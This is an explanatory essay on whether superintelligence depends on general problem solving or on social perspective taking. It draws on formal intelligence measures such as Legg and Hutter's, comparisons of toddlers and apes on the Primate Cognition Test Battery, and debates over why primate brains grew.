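# Superintelligence and social intelligence: is the core general problem solving, perspective taking, or both?

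## What is meant by superintelligence, general intelligence and perspective taking

Superintelligence is a mind or system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. None exists yet, and researchers disagree about what kind of ability a machine would need to get that far. Some picture a solitary problem solver that finds patterns in data and uses them to plan better than any person could. Such a machine would treat other people as one more thing to predict. Others start from the way human beings become intelligent, by learning to speak, count and argue from people who already can, and they expect machines to need interaction with others too. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, trace intelligence to millions of generations of living things interacting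 with one another, and they doubt that the future of machine intelligence lies in single systems with nobody to compete or collaborate with. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, write that language models that can take actions can also become more intelligent through interaction, as people do.

Part of this disagreement is about facts and part of it is about words, and the words are easier to sort out.

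### Definitions of superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. That inference requires only skill at machine design, but his definition covers every intellectual activity. Bargaining, teaching and deceiving are intellectual activities on any ordinary reading, so a machine that was hopeless with people would not meet the definition.

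The definition at the head of this section follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thought that any one of these could, given time, develop the technology to build the others. In the collective form, no single member needs to be superintelligent, and the group's higher performance may come from how its members divide the work and pass on results.

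Campaigners now use wording close to Good's. A petition by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quoted in September 2026, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Definitions of this sort go by coverage, and they settle a piece of the dispute by stipulation: dealing with people is on the list of tasks, so a superintelligence must be good at it. They leave open whether the machine would need a distinct social ability for those tasks, or whether general intelligence would do. General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many unrelated domains, including unfamiliar ones. (Psychologists also connect the phrase with the g factor, the statistical factor behind the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on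 others.)

Hector Zenil, who leads a research team at King's College London, defines superintelligence by two abilities rather than by coverage. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he described a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. He added that humans are perhaps better at social intelligence than at logic, and that his team did not want to test social intelligence. In the team's test, reported in *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues gave language models short binary strings and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. A formula that captured a pattern could receive full marks, depending on how much it compressed the string. Listing the positions of the ones counted for a tenth as much, and copying the string for a hundredth. The best language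 model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1, and the newer ChatGPT-5 scored zero. The team's own method, which searches for short programs that generate the string, scores 1 by design.

That last figure makes it hard to accept this as a test of superintelligence in Good's sense. A sequence compressor that can't hold a conversation gets a perfect score, while the chatbots score close to zero, even though the same Nautilus article describes an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a sixty-year-old mathematics problem. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues grant that a system could excel on their test while lacking any social intelligence or common sense. Their definition is more useful as a clear statement of the solitary picture, in which intelligence means finding the short description behind the data and predicting from it, and everything else is secondary.

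### Universal intelligence, and how little company counts in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) had earlier tried to combine Good's breadth with mathematical precision in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. The environment is whatever sends the observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up in two coin tosses and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

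The measure adds up an agent's performance over every such environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- $\mu$ is a single environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
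- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A trillion zeros in a row have a short program. A long random string almost never does.
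- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each additional bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which nobody considers the intelligent answer. They give simple environments more weight so that agents benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations. IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment in $E$ by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter present it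 under the heading of a super intelligent agent. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$.

The formula contains only one agent, $\pi$, so a chess opponent, a teacher or a crowd of customers can appear only as part of some environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter accept this. Commenting on a definition that tied intelligence to advancement within a particular culture, they note that culture is part of the agent's environment. The measure therefore does not exclude social life, but how much weight it gives to social life is a problem.

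Social ability counts for almost nothing in $\Upsilon$, according to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. If environments are picked at random with these weights, the probability of finding other agents in them is close to zero for most reference computers. This is because an environment's weight falls exponentially with the length of its program, and a program for an environment with a competent opponent has to specify the opponent as well as the setting. If that takes an extra 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 typed characters, the weight falls by a factor of roughly $10^{301}$. Since $V$ never exceeds 1, all the social environments together can contribute no more to $\Upsilon$ than their combined weight, so an agent that failed in every one of them would lose hardly any of its score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare the result to defining intelligence for life on Mars.

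The objection is good but has limits. A short program might describe simple physical laws from which living things evolve, so a world full of agents could have a short description. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but judge its probability negligible for many reference computers. This is a judgement about typical machines, not a theorem about all of them, and they concede in a footnote that some reference computer would give social environments plenty of weight, though finding it would be about as hard as writing down the desired weights by hand. The objection also doesn't show that AIXI would be bad with people. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, which would include many environments containing other agents. (It would not include a world containing a second AIXI, since $E$ holds only computable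 environments and AIXI is not computable.) The objection does make the measure less useful for comparing agents well short of the ideal, because one may be far better than another at dealing with other agents and still score almost the same.

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports a little experimental evidence from a prototype test based on these ideas. The test-taker moves among a few connected cells. A character named Good leaves positive rewards behind it, and a character named Evil leaves negative ones. Both repeat a fixed sequence of moves, so neither reacts to the other or to the test-taker. Humans and relatively simple learning programs got similar scores. This may be because the test lacked social interaction, or because it gave too little credit for building new knowledge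 on old. It may also be because a very simple program can beat the cleverest human on very simple tasks, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out. The result shows that something was missing from the test, but it doesn't establish that the missing element was other minds.

Their proposed replacement, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, includes other agents in the test environment. It starts with a random environment and a population of random agents, with simple agents the most probable. Agents that earn little reward tend to die and be replaced by new ones. Now and then the whole environment changes, which favors agents that cope with one another over agents adapted to one setting. The surrounding agents become more capable as the process runs, and a test-taker's intelligence is its performance among them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that the distribution is uncomputable and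 full of free choices, including the number of agents and rounds, and that larger numbers make the definition more social.

How much social ability counts therefore depends on the formula's settings. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's formula, which weights environments by Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them. Without an agreed reason for the weights, neither formula can settle the dispute.

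### Understanding other minds

Social cognition is the set of abilities an agent uses to understand, predict, learn from and deal with other agents. One part of it is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Perspective taking is the part of theory of mind that involves working out, from another agent's position, what that agent sees, knows or wants.

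Psychologists' standard example is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, a child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. To reach it using theory of mind, the child has to work out that Sally did not see the move (perspective taking), conclude that she still believes the marble is in the basket, and combine that belief with her wish for the marble. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is, but most children answer correctly by about age five.

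The design is clever because a child who answers from their own knowledge gets it wrong. If Anne had not moved the marble, a child could have answered correctly by saying where it was, without considering what Sally believed. The task is still an imperfect measure of theory of mind. The child must also follow the story, remember where the marble was and resist pointing to where it is now. A child who has learned that people look for things where they left them could also pass without thinking about beliefs.

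Perspective taking in the technical sense does not imply sympathy, although the everyday phrase "seeing things from someone else's point of view" suggests it. A child who knows that Sally will look for her marble in the basket, when it has been moved to the box, can tell her where it is or take it before she finds it. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, make the same distinction for machines. They define social intelligence by how well an agent performs among other agents, and exclude generosity and openness because an agent can be very sociable and perform very badly. Their definition has a competitive form, in which agents want the same rewards, and a cooperative form, in which they share them. A swindler could score well on both, so superhuman perspective taking would not be evidence that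 a machine cared about anyone.

### Origin, composition and unit

The question "Is intelligence social?" can mean at least three things, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The origin question is what produced human intelligence. According to the social brain hypothesis, the demands of group life drove the growth of primate brains. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans surpass other apes mainly through early skills for learning from and communicating with others. These skills make cumulative culture possible, in which each generation learns from the last and improves on its knowledge. Neither hypothesis, even if true, would settle what the resulting mind is like. For example, a girl who learned arithmetic by haggling at her mother's market stall can later use the same arithmetic to do her accounts alone.

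The composition question is whether social and general ability are separate in a finished mind. Even complete separation would not determine whether the first superintelligence was one machine with both abilities or an organisation in which some members did the engineering and others did the negotiating.

The unit question is whether the thing that becomes superintelligent is one mind or a group. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from that of its members. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that a "massive cluster of AIs" smarter together than all of humanity would certainly count as superintelligence. But every member of such a cluster might be a copy of one system that had learned everything alone, so a superintelligent group would not show that problem-solving ability has to come from social life.

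Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conflate these questions when they argue for their own distribution. They write that intelligence evolved through interaction with other living beings, and so they define it as performance among agents of similar intelligence. But how intelligence originated does not determine what to measure in every mind, including one that never evolved. The definition may still be a good one, but it needs a different defence, for instance that machines will have to work in a world full of people and other machines.

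## Apes and toddlers on the same tests

The cultural intelligence hypothesis traces the human advantage to early social skills, so there should be an age at which children already outdo apes in dealing with people but not yet in dealing with objects. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) looked for this pattern by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years away from reading or school arithmetic.

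According to the rival general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains give humans better memory, faster learning and longer-range planning on any kind of problem. If that is right, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, children should win on tasks about people and roughly tie on tasks about objects. Both hypotheses put the children ahead on social tasks, so a purely social test could not have decided between them. The children's age also matters, because ten-year-olds would presumably have won at nearly everything, and nobody could have told how much of their lead came from school.

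### The tasks and the scores

Herrmann and colleagues' Primate Cognition Test Battery has ten physical tasks (on space, quantities and causes) and six social tasks (on social learning, communication and theory of mind). In most tasks, a human experimenter sat behind a table and the participant chose between cups or other objects. Each participant took three to five hours to complete the battery, spread over several days. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with human carers.

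One physical task, transposition, resembles the shell game. The experimenter puts a reward under one of three cups in full view and then swaps the cups, and the participant has to pick the one that now holds the reward. In the noise task, the experimenter hides the reward in one of two closed cups. She then shakes one cup, which rattles if it holds the reward. If the cup is silent, the participant has to infer that the reward is in the other one.

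In the social task on intentions, the participant watches someone try and fail to get a reward hidden in a cup. She struggles with the cup's lid or reaches for the cup from behind a barrier. The participant can find the reward by working out which cup she wanted. In the social learning task, an experimenter shows how to get a reward out of an object such as a transparent tube, for instance by shaking it, and the participant scores by getting the reward in the same way.

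The table gives the average proportion of correct responses that Herrmann and colleagues report.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
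| Theory of mind | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this pattern, which counts against the idea that humans lead by the same margin on every kind of task. The scores are only suitable for comparing species on the same tasks, though. A participant could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so chimpanzees' scores of 0.68 on the physical tasks and 0.36 on the social ones don't mean they are half as good at understanding minds as objects.

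Children and chimpanzees also differed on individual physical tasks, despite their similar overall averages. Children did better at following a hidden reward, at the noise task, at spotting a reward from the bump it made under a cloth or board, and at choosing a tool that would work. Chimpanzees did better at transposition, at adding quantities and at using a stick to rake in a reward, where they scored 0.74 to the children's 0.23. The stick task was a single trial, but it makes up a quarter of the causality score. Without it, the children's causality average rises to 0.80 and the chimpanzees' falls to 0.63. The overall physical averages become about 0.73 and 0.67, which would give the children a small lead, though still far smaller than their social lead.

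### Shared intentionality

Michael Tomasello, who co-wrote the 2007 study, attributes the children's lead on the social tests to shared intentionality, meaning acting together with joint goals and joint attention. Two people have a joint goal when each intends to do something with the other and knows that the other intends it too. They have joint attention when both attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. Two chimpanzees can stare at the same fruit without having joint attention.

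Tomasello and colleagues argue that great apes understand the basics of intentional action, so a chimpanzee can see that another chimpanzee is trying to get the fruit. But they argue that apes do not take part in activities with joint intentions and attention. In their view, humans do so partly because they can represent a goal as "ours" and partly because they want to share what is on their minds.

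Children begin to point at things around their first birthday simply to get someone else to look, as MacLean (2016) describes in *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*. When an adult points for them, they assume the adult is being helpful and look for something relevant to what the two of them are doing. Apes can learn to point at food they want, but they do not point to share information, and they tend to do poorly at finding hidden food when someone points to it for them.

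Two of the battery's communication tasks fit this account well. When participants had to point at a cup to get the reward inside it, children, chimpanzees and orangutans all scored between 0.72 and 0.74. When they had to find a reward from the experimenter's cues, such as a look or a pointing finger, children scored 0.84 and chimpanzees 0.63, where guessing would give about 0.5.

Joint attention leads to language by helping children learn words. Suppose a father says "whisk" while looking into a drawer full of utensils. His daughter can learn the word only if she works out which object he means, and the best way to do that is to follow his attention. MacLean reports that children make such inferences by age two. Teaching also relies on children expecting help. A child who assumes that a demonstration is for her benefit can copy a step before she understands its purpose. She can then learn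 number words, tools and methods that other people worked out long before she was born, and these also make her better at physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues therefore describe early social skill as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human cognition.

The children scored higher than the apes on most of the social tasks. Shared intentionality is one explanation, but the battery didn't test it directly, since none of the tasks required a participant to pursue a joint goal with the experimenter. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from other research.

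### A human examiner

De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that using only human examiners handicapped the apes specifically on the social tasks. The examiner's species makes little difference to an object such as a cup, but the children saw gestures and demonstrations from their own species, while the apes saw them from another. The critics also noted that the children received spoken instructions and sat with a parent, who might have given them unintended cues, while the apes were alone and confined and could not be told what to do. Apes also learn a lot from other apes. Wild chimpanzee groups have their own traditions, and captive apes have faithfully passed on techniques within and between groups.

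Herrmann and colleagues replied on the same pages that most of these differences affected both kinds of task, so the differences could not explain why the children led on only one. This seems right, since a parent's glance at the correct cup would have helped a child in transposition as much as in the intentions task. The remaining difference was the species of the examiner. Where possible, Herrmann and colleagues had chosen social tasks on which earlier research had found no substantial difference between human and ape partners. They had also measured how readily each participant approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and within each species shyness did not correlate with social scores. The one study they knew of that had compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference.

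One study is weak evidence for such an important claim. Haun (2016) notes that the 2007 experiment matched the barriers between participant and demonstrator across species but did not give the apes a demonstrator of their own species. Haun adds that matching both might reveal similarities in social learning.

The chimpanzees' score of 0.10 for social learning is also poor evidence of how much they can learn by watching, because the test scored copying a method. In their reply, Herrmann and colleagues stated that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, while children more often copy the exact method. Tomasello (2018) recalls drawing a similar contrast in his earlier work on tools, where chimpanzees reproduced the result and children reproduced the actions, but he adds that later research required him to soften it somewhat. Social learning makes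 up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's score is about 0.68 and the chimpanzees' about 0.49, a gap that is smaller by nearly half but still large.

Changing the examiner's species might not make the remaining tasks fair either. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that it makes little sense to test whether an ape follows a human's pointing finger to food. Apes in the wild rarely inform one another about external events, and they compete for food, so an ape has no reason to expect to be shown where food is hidden. A chimpanzee examiner who pointed at the right cup would be just as strange. But accepting this criticism means accepting much of Tomasello's view, because he proposes that apes differ from humans in not expecting help.

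Competitive tests reveal more of what apes can do. According to MacLean, the first positive evidence that chimpanzees take another's perspective came from contests with other chimpanzees, after cooperative tests with humans had failed to produce any. Other studies have tested whether chimpanzees understand false beliefs, which the 2007 battery did not cover. Chimpanzees look in anticipation towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object to be, even though the chimpanzees themselves know it is no longer there. Bräuer and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees seem to understand false beliefs, at least implicitly.

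The test resembles the story of Sally and her marble, but where an ape looks is weaker evidence than an answer, and a learned rule about where others search would again be enough to explain the result. Even on this cautious reading, chimpanzees predict others' behaviour when their own knowledge of the object would mislead them. This makes it hard to argue that apes lack theory of mind altogether. It is more defensible to say that apes use such skills mainly for their own ends, while humans also use them to share attention and goals.

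### Ravens, monkeys and lemurs

Results from other animals raise doubts about what some of the tasks measure. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which chose by pecking or pointing with their beaks, and tested them at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. The ravens did about as well on social tasks as on physical ones, and their performance did not change detectably with age. They did clearly worse than chimpanzees and orangutans on spatial tasks but broadly matched them on the rest. A sample of eight, one of which dropped out, can't establish that two species are equal, and the people who tested the ravens had also raised them. Still, it is surprising that four-month-old birds did about as well as adult apes on so much of the battery.

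In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of apes. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) tested three species of lemur, whose ancestors split from those of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. Lemurs did worse than apes on the physical tasks overall but matched them on the social ones. This was true even of the mouse lemur, which forages alone and has a brain less than 1/200 the size of a chimpanzee's.

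The oddest result came from the intentions task, where ring-tailed lemurs chose the right cup 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the chimpanzees in the 2007 study and 85% for the children. It is unlikely that lemurs understand human intentions as well as toddlers do and far better than chimpanzees do. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that monkeys and lemurs may have just connected the repeated hand movements with the nearby cup, and they find it puzzling that the apes didn't do the same. The children may have solved the task by understanding what the person wanted, but their score doesn't show that they did. Pika and colleagues make a similar point about gaze following, the other task on the theory of mind scale, which they say is a precursor of theory of mind and should not count as the full ability.

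Even with these caveats, the children beat both ape species on five of the six social tasks. But "theory of mind" is too strong a label for the part of the battery given that name.

### After age two

The tie on the physical tests compares toddlers, who still have most of their development ahead of them, with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. The toddlers' scores measure what they could do at two and a half, not how much they would go on to learn. The tie therefore can't support the conclusion some readers draw from it, that humans have better social skills than chimpanzees but no more general capacity.

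In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, Wobber and colleagues (2014) gave 14 tasks, many of them from the 2007 battery, to 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos between about two and four years old. On physical tasks, the youngest children, who averaged 22 months, did as well as apes of the same age, but children were ahead at about three and well ahead at four. The apes' average did not improve detectably with age. On social tasks, even the youngest children were ahead, and the lead grew with age. Attention and motivation don't seem to explain the difference, because children and apes did not differ on control tasks for both.

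The results at later ages suggest that the equality on physical tasks in the 2007 study was temporary, and that children later pull ahead on both physical and social tasks. The 2007 result still counts against the strong version of the general intelligence hypothesis, on which humans lead equally in every domain from the start, but it is compatible with a weaker version in which humans have a greater general capacity to learn that takes several years to show.

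The order of events fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis, since the social lead comes first and the physical lead follows. But a powerful general learner might well produce the same order. Babies depend on other people and spend their days among them, so people may be the first subject on which such a learner gets enough practice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change a child's social experience without changing its other learning. In a passage that MacLean quotes, Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy imagine the extreme case of a child who grows up alone on a desert island. They think the child's adult cognitive skills might not differ very much from those of other great apes.

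Nobody can run that experiment, and even the predicted result would show only that human minds need culture, not why humans benefit from it so much more than apes do. The apes in the 2007 study had grown up in close contact with humans, yet none of them went on to learn school arithmetic. Something in children lets them learn more from human company than apes do, and either a special social skill or a stronger general capacity to learn could be part of it.

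### Origins and finished minds

The 2007 study found that by two and a half, before any schooling, human children differ from apes more in how they deal with people than in how they deal with objects. This makes it plausible that social learning and communication played a large part in producing human intelligence, but it doesn't explain why those skills evolved. Herrmann and colleagues write that the ecological conditions are unknown and offer complex collaboration, such as hunting or gathering together, as one hypothesis.

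Their inference about the past also relies on living chimpanzees as a stand-in for the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. They suggest that a two-year-old's physical cognition is still basically equivalent to that of this ancestor, which lived some six million years ago. Moll (2016) objects that living chimpanzees are a questionable model of the ancestor. Chimpanzees have been evolving for just as long as humans have. If the ancestor was more cooperative than living chimpanzees are, part of the social gap comes from changes in the chimpanzee lineage.

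Testing whether two abilities are separate within a species requires comparing individuals of that species. A difference between two species' average scores isn't enough. Swimmers have broader shoulders and stronger lungs than office workers, but that doesn't show whether the swimmers with the broadest shoulders also have the strongest lungs. Factor analysis compares individuals by looking for groups of tasks on which the same ones tend to do well.

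Factor analyses of children's and chimpanzees' scores on the battery have given different results on whether social ability is a separate factor. Wobber and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis that found a distinct social factor in two-and-a-half-year-old children and a spatial factor in both children and chimpanzees. Pika and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of the original data on both species that also found a spatial factor but did not support the division into physical and social domains. Even if the analyses agreed, their human results would apply only to toddlers, whose abilities might separate or merge as they grow up.

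Herrmann and colleagues raise the possibility that humans are distinctive in their ability to reason about hidden causes in general, with beliefs and desires as a special case. This would remove the division between social and physical reasoning. It may explain why the children did better than the apes on causal tasks where they had to make a judgement before handling any objects, such as inferring from a rattle where the reward was. They add that this ability could still have evolved first for understanding other people and only later spread to the physical world. An adult would then use the same ability to work out why a friend is angry and why a car won't start, even though its origin was social.

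## Why primate and human brains grew

A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to about 450 and a human's about 1,300 to 1,400, according to Alex DeCasien in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) report in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that the brain uses about 20% of a resting human adult's energy, and that this share peaks at about 66% in childhood. An animal with a bigger brain has to find more food or use less energy on the rest of its body, so the brain must bring some benefit that makes up for the energy it uses. For half a century, researchers have argued over whether that benefit came mainly from dealing with other animals or from finding food.

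### Humphrey's argument

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another. Apes in laboratories solve problems that require real reasoning, yet he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains seemed to have the simplest life of any animal in the forest. Natural selection should remove abilities that an animal doesn't need, so practical problems didn't seem to explain why apes are so clever.

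He distinguishes two levels of intelligence. An animal shows the lower level when it expects something to happen because it has happened before in similar circumstances. It shows the higher level, which he calls creative, when it works out what will follow from a combination of events that is new to it.

Humphrey argues that practical life mostly requires the lower level. One researcher who tried fishing for termites as chimpanzees do could not work out in advance which kind of probe to use or where to push it in. He had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. In northern Zaire, people drummed on termite mounds with sticks, which sounds like rain and brings the termites up. Humphrey suspects somebody discovered this by luck and everyone since has learned it from others. A group that already has good techniques therefore needs to invent less.

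But learning from others requires a group in which the young stay dependent for years and live alongside experienced adults. The more useful this learning is, the more selection favours a long childhood and the company of older animals. Several generations then live together and quarrel over food and mates. To do well, an animal has to outmanoeuvre the others without breaking up the group it depends on.

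Humphrey thinks social life requires the higher level of intelligence because a rival, unlike a termite mound, plans a response, so the problem changes while the animal is trying to solve it. He compares social life to chess, in which a player has to consider possible moves, the replies to each, and the moves that could follow. With three options at each turn, a player has 9 outcomes to consider after one exchange and 81 after two.

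The last step in Humphrey's argument is what he calls an evolutionary ratchet. Rivals become harder to outwit as the average member of the species becomes cleverer, whereas fruit doesn't become harder to find when monkeys get better at remembering where it grows. If outwitting others leads to more offspring, and the ability is heritable, each generation faces stronger competition than the last. Humphrey expected the process to stop when social life took up too much time, since the more time an animal spends socialising, the more productive it has to be in the time left.

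Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence* gave this idea its best-known name, which emphasizes manipulation. For example, a few monkeys in a troop might learn to look away from hidden food when a dominant animal is near. They would eat better and leave more offspring, and after many generations most of the troop could do it. A dominant animal that saw through the trick would then have an advantage, and if that ability spread too, a subtler trick would become useful. This arms race can continue with no change in the climate or the food supply. If this explanation is right, animals in complex societies should become more intelligent until the disadvantages of a bigger brain outweigh the benefits.

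The social arms race alone doesn't explain why humans became so much more intelligent than baboons, which also live in large, competitive groups. Humphrey's explanation relies on ecology. He suggests that technical knowledge became more useful when human ancestors moved onto the savanna, which made schooling more valuable and societies more complex. His claim that practical life is easy also has a weakness. He writes that the gorillas' food was easy to harvest "provided they knew where to find it", but according to the rival hypothesis, large brains evolved because they helped animals know where to find food.

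In a postscript, Humphrey wrote that his thesis needed evidence of a correlation across species between social complexity and individual intelligence. He saw possible exceptions in wolves, which have complex societies but perhaps not the intelligence to match, and in orangutans, which are intelligent but perhaps lack similarly complex societies. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of an agreed way to measure either social complexity or intelligence.

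### Neocortex and group size

In 1992, the Oxford psychologist Robin Dunbar used average group size to measure a species' social complexity and the neocortex ratio to measure its brain. This ratio is the volume of the neocortex (the part most involved in reasoning and, in humans, language) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. DeCasien recounts that Dunbar's plots showed the ratio rising with group size but not with the percentage of fruit in the diet.

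According to the social brain hypothesis, group size matters because an animal has to keep track of how the others in its group get on with each other as well as with it. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs, and a group of 40 contains 780. The hypothesis rests largely on this growth in the number of pairs.

In a more recent manuscript, *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, Dunbar argues that the relationship between group size and relative neocortex size has steps. He sorts primates into four grades with average groups of 3.2, 9.0, 17.4 and 34.9 animals. In his view, small groups can hold together if their members pay attention to one another, medium-sized groups rely on grooming, and large groups need special skills for managing relationships between animals that seldom interact. Before the sorting, relative neocortex size explained only about 10% of the variation in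 group size under ordinary regression. He formed the grades according to each species' distance from a line relating group size to neocortex size, so the large differences in group size between grades partly result from how he sorted the species.

Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a complex society. DeCasien noticed that one study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another had found them in species whose males and females both have several mates. Both findings were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. It is easy to argue either that a lasting bond takes more intelligence or that managing several partners does, so anyone testing the hypothesis needs to choose a measure of social complexity before looking at the brains.

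### Diet and shared ancestry

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared brain sizes across more than 140 primate species, where earlier studies had used at most 43. They left out humans, whose brains are so large that including them could distort the result. After controlling for body size and shared ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

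Big animals tend to have big brains, so the researchers control for body size by asking whether a species' brain is larger than expected for its body. They also control for ancestry, because related species are not independent evidence. Suppose one ancient monkey happened to have a large brain and live in large groups, and its twenty descendant species inherited both traits. A simple plot would contain twenty points in favour of the social brain hypothesis, although the two traits might have come together only once, by chance.

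The usual remedy is a regression that expects related species to resemble each other. With group size and diet as the predictors, a simple version is:

$$\log B_i = a + b\log M_i + c\log G_i + dF_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)=\sigma^2\lambda\, t_{ij} \quad (i\neq j)$$

- $B_i$, $M_i$ and $G_i$ are the brain size, body mass and group size of species $i$.
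- $F_i$ is 1 if the species eats mainly leaves and 0 if it doesn't.
- $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are numbers that the researchers estimate. The social brain hypothesis predicts that $c$ is positive, and the diet hypothesis that $d$ is negative.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the species' brain size that the predictors leave unexplained.
- $t_{ij}$ is the length of evolutionary history that species $i$ and $j$ shared before they split, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale of the unexplained variation.
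- $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly that shared history shows in the unexplained part. At 0, every species counts as an independent case. Near 1, close relatives add much less new evidence.

Dunbar does not control for shared ancestry in his manuscript. He argues that primate social habits and life histories carry almost no trace of ancestry, that the methods smooth over the grades he is looking for, and that unnecessary terms make a test less sensitive. But whether the correction matters here depends on the variation in brain size that the model leaves unexplained, and that variation strongly reflects ancestry. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (2017), Powell, Isler and Barton estimated $\lambda$, which measures this pattern, at close to 1 in both of their main datasets.

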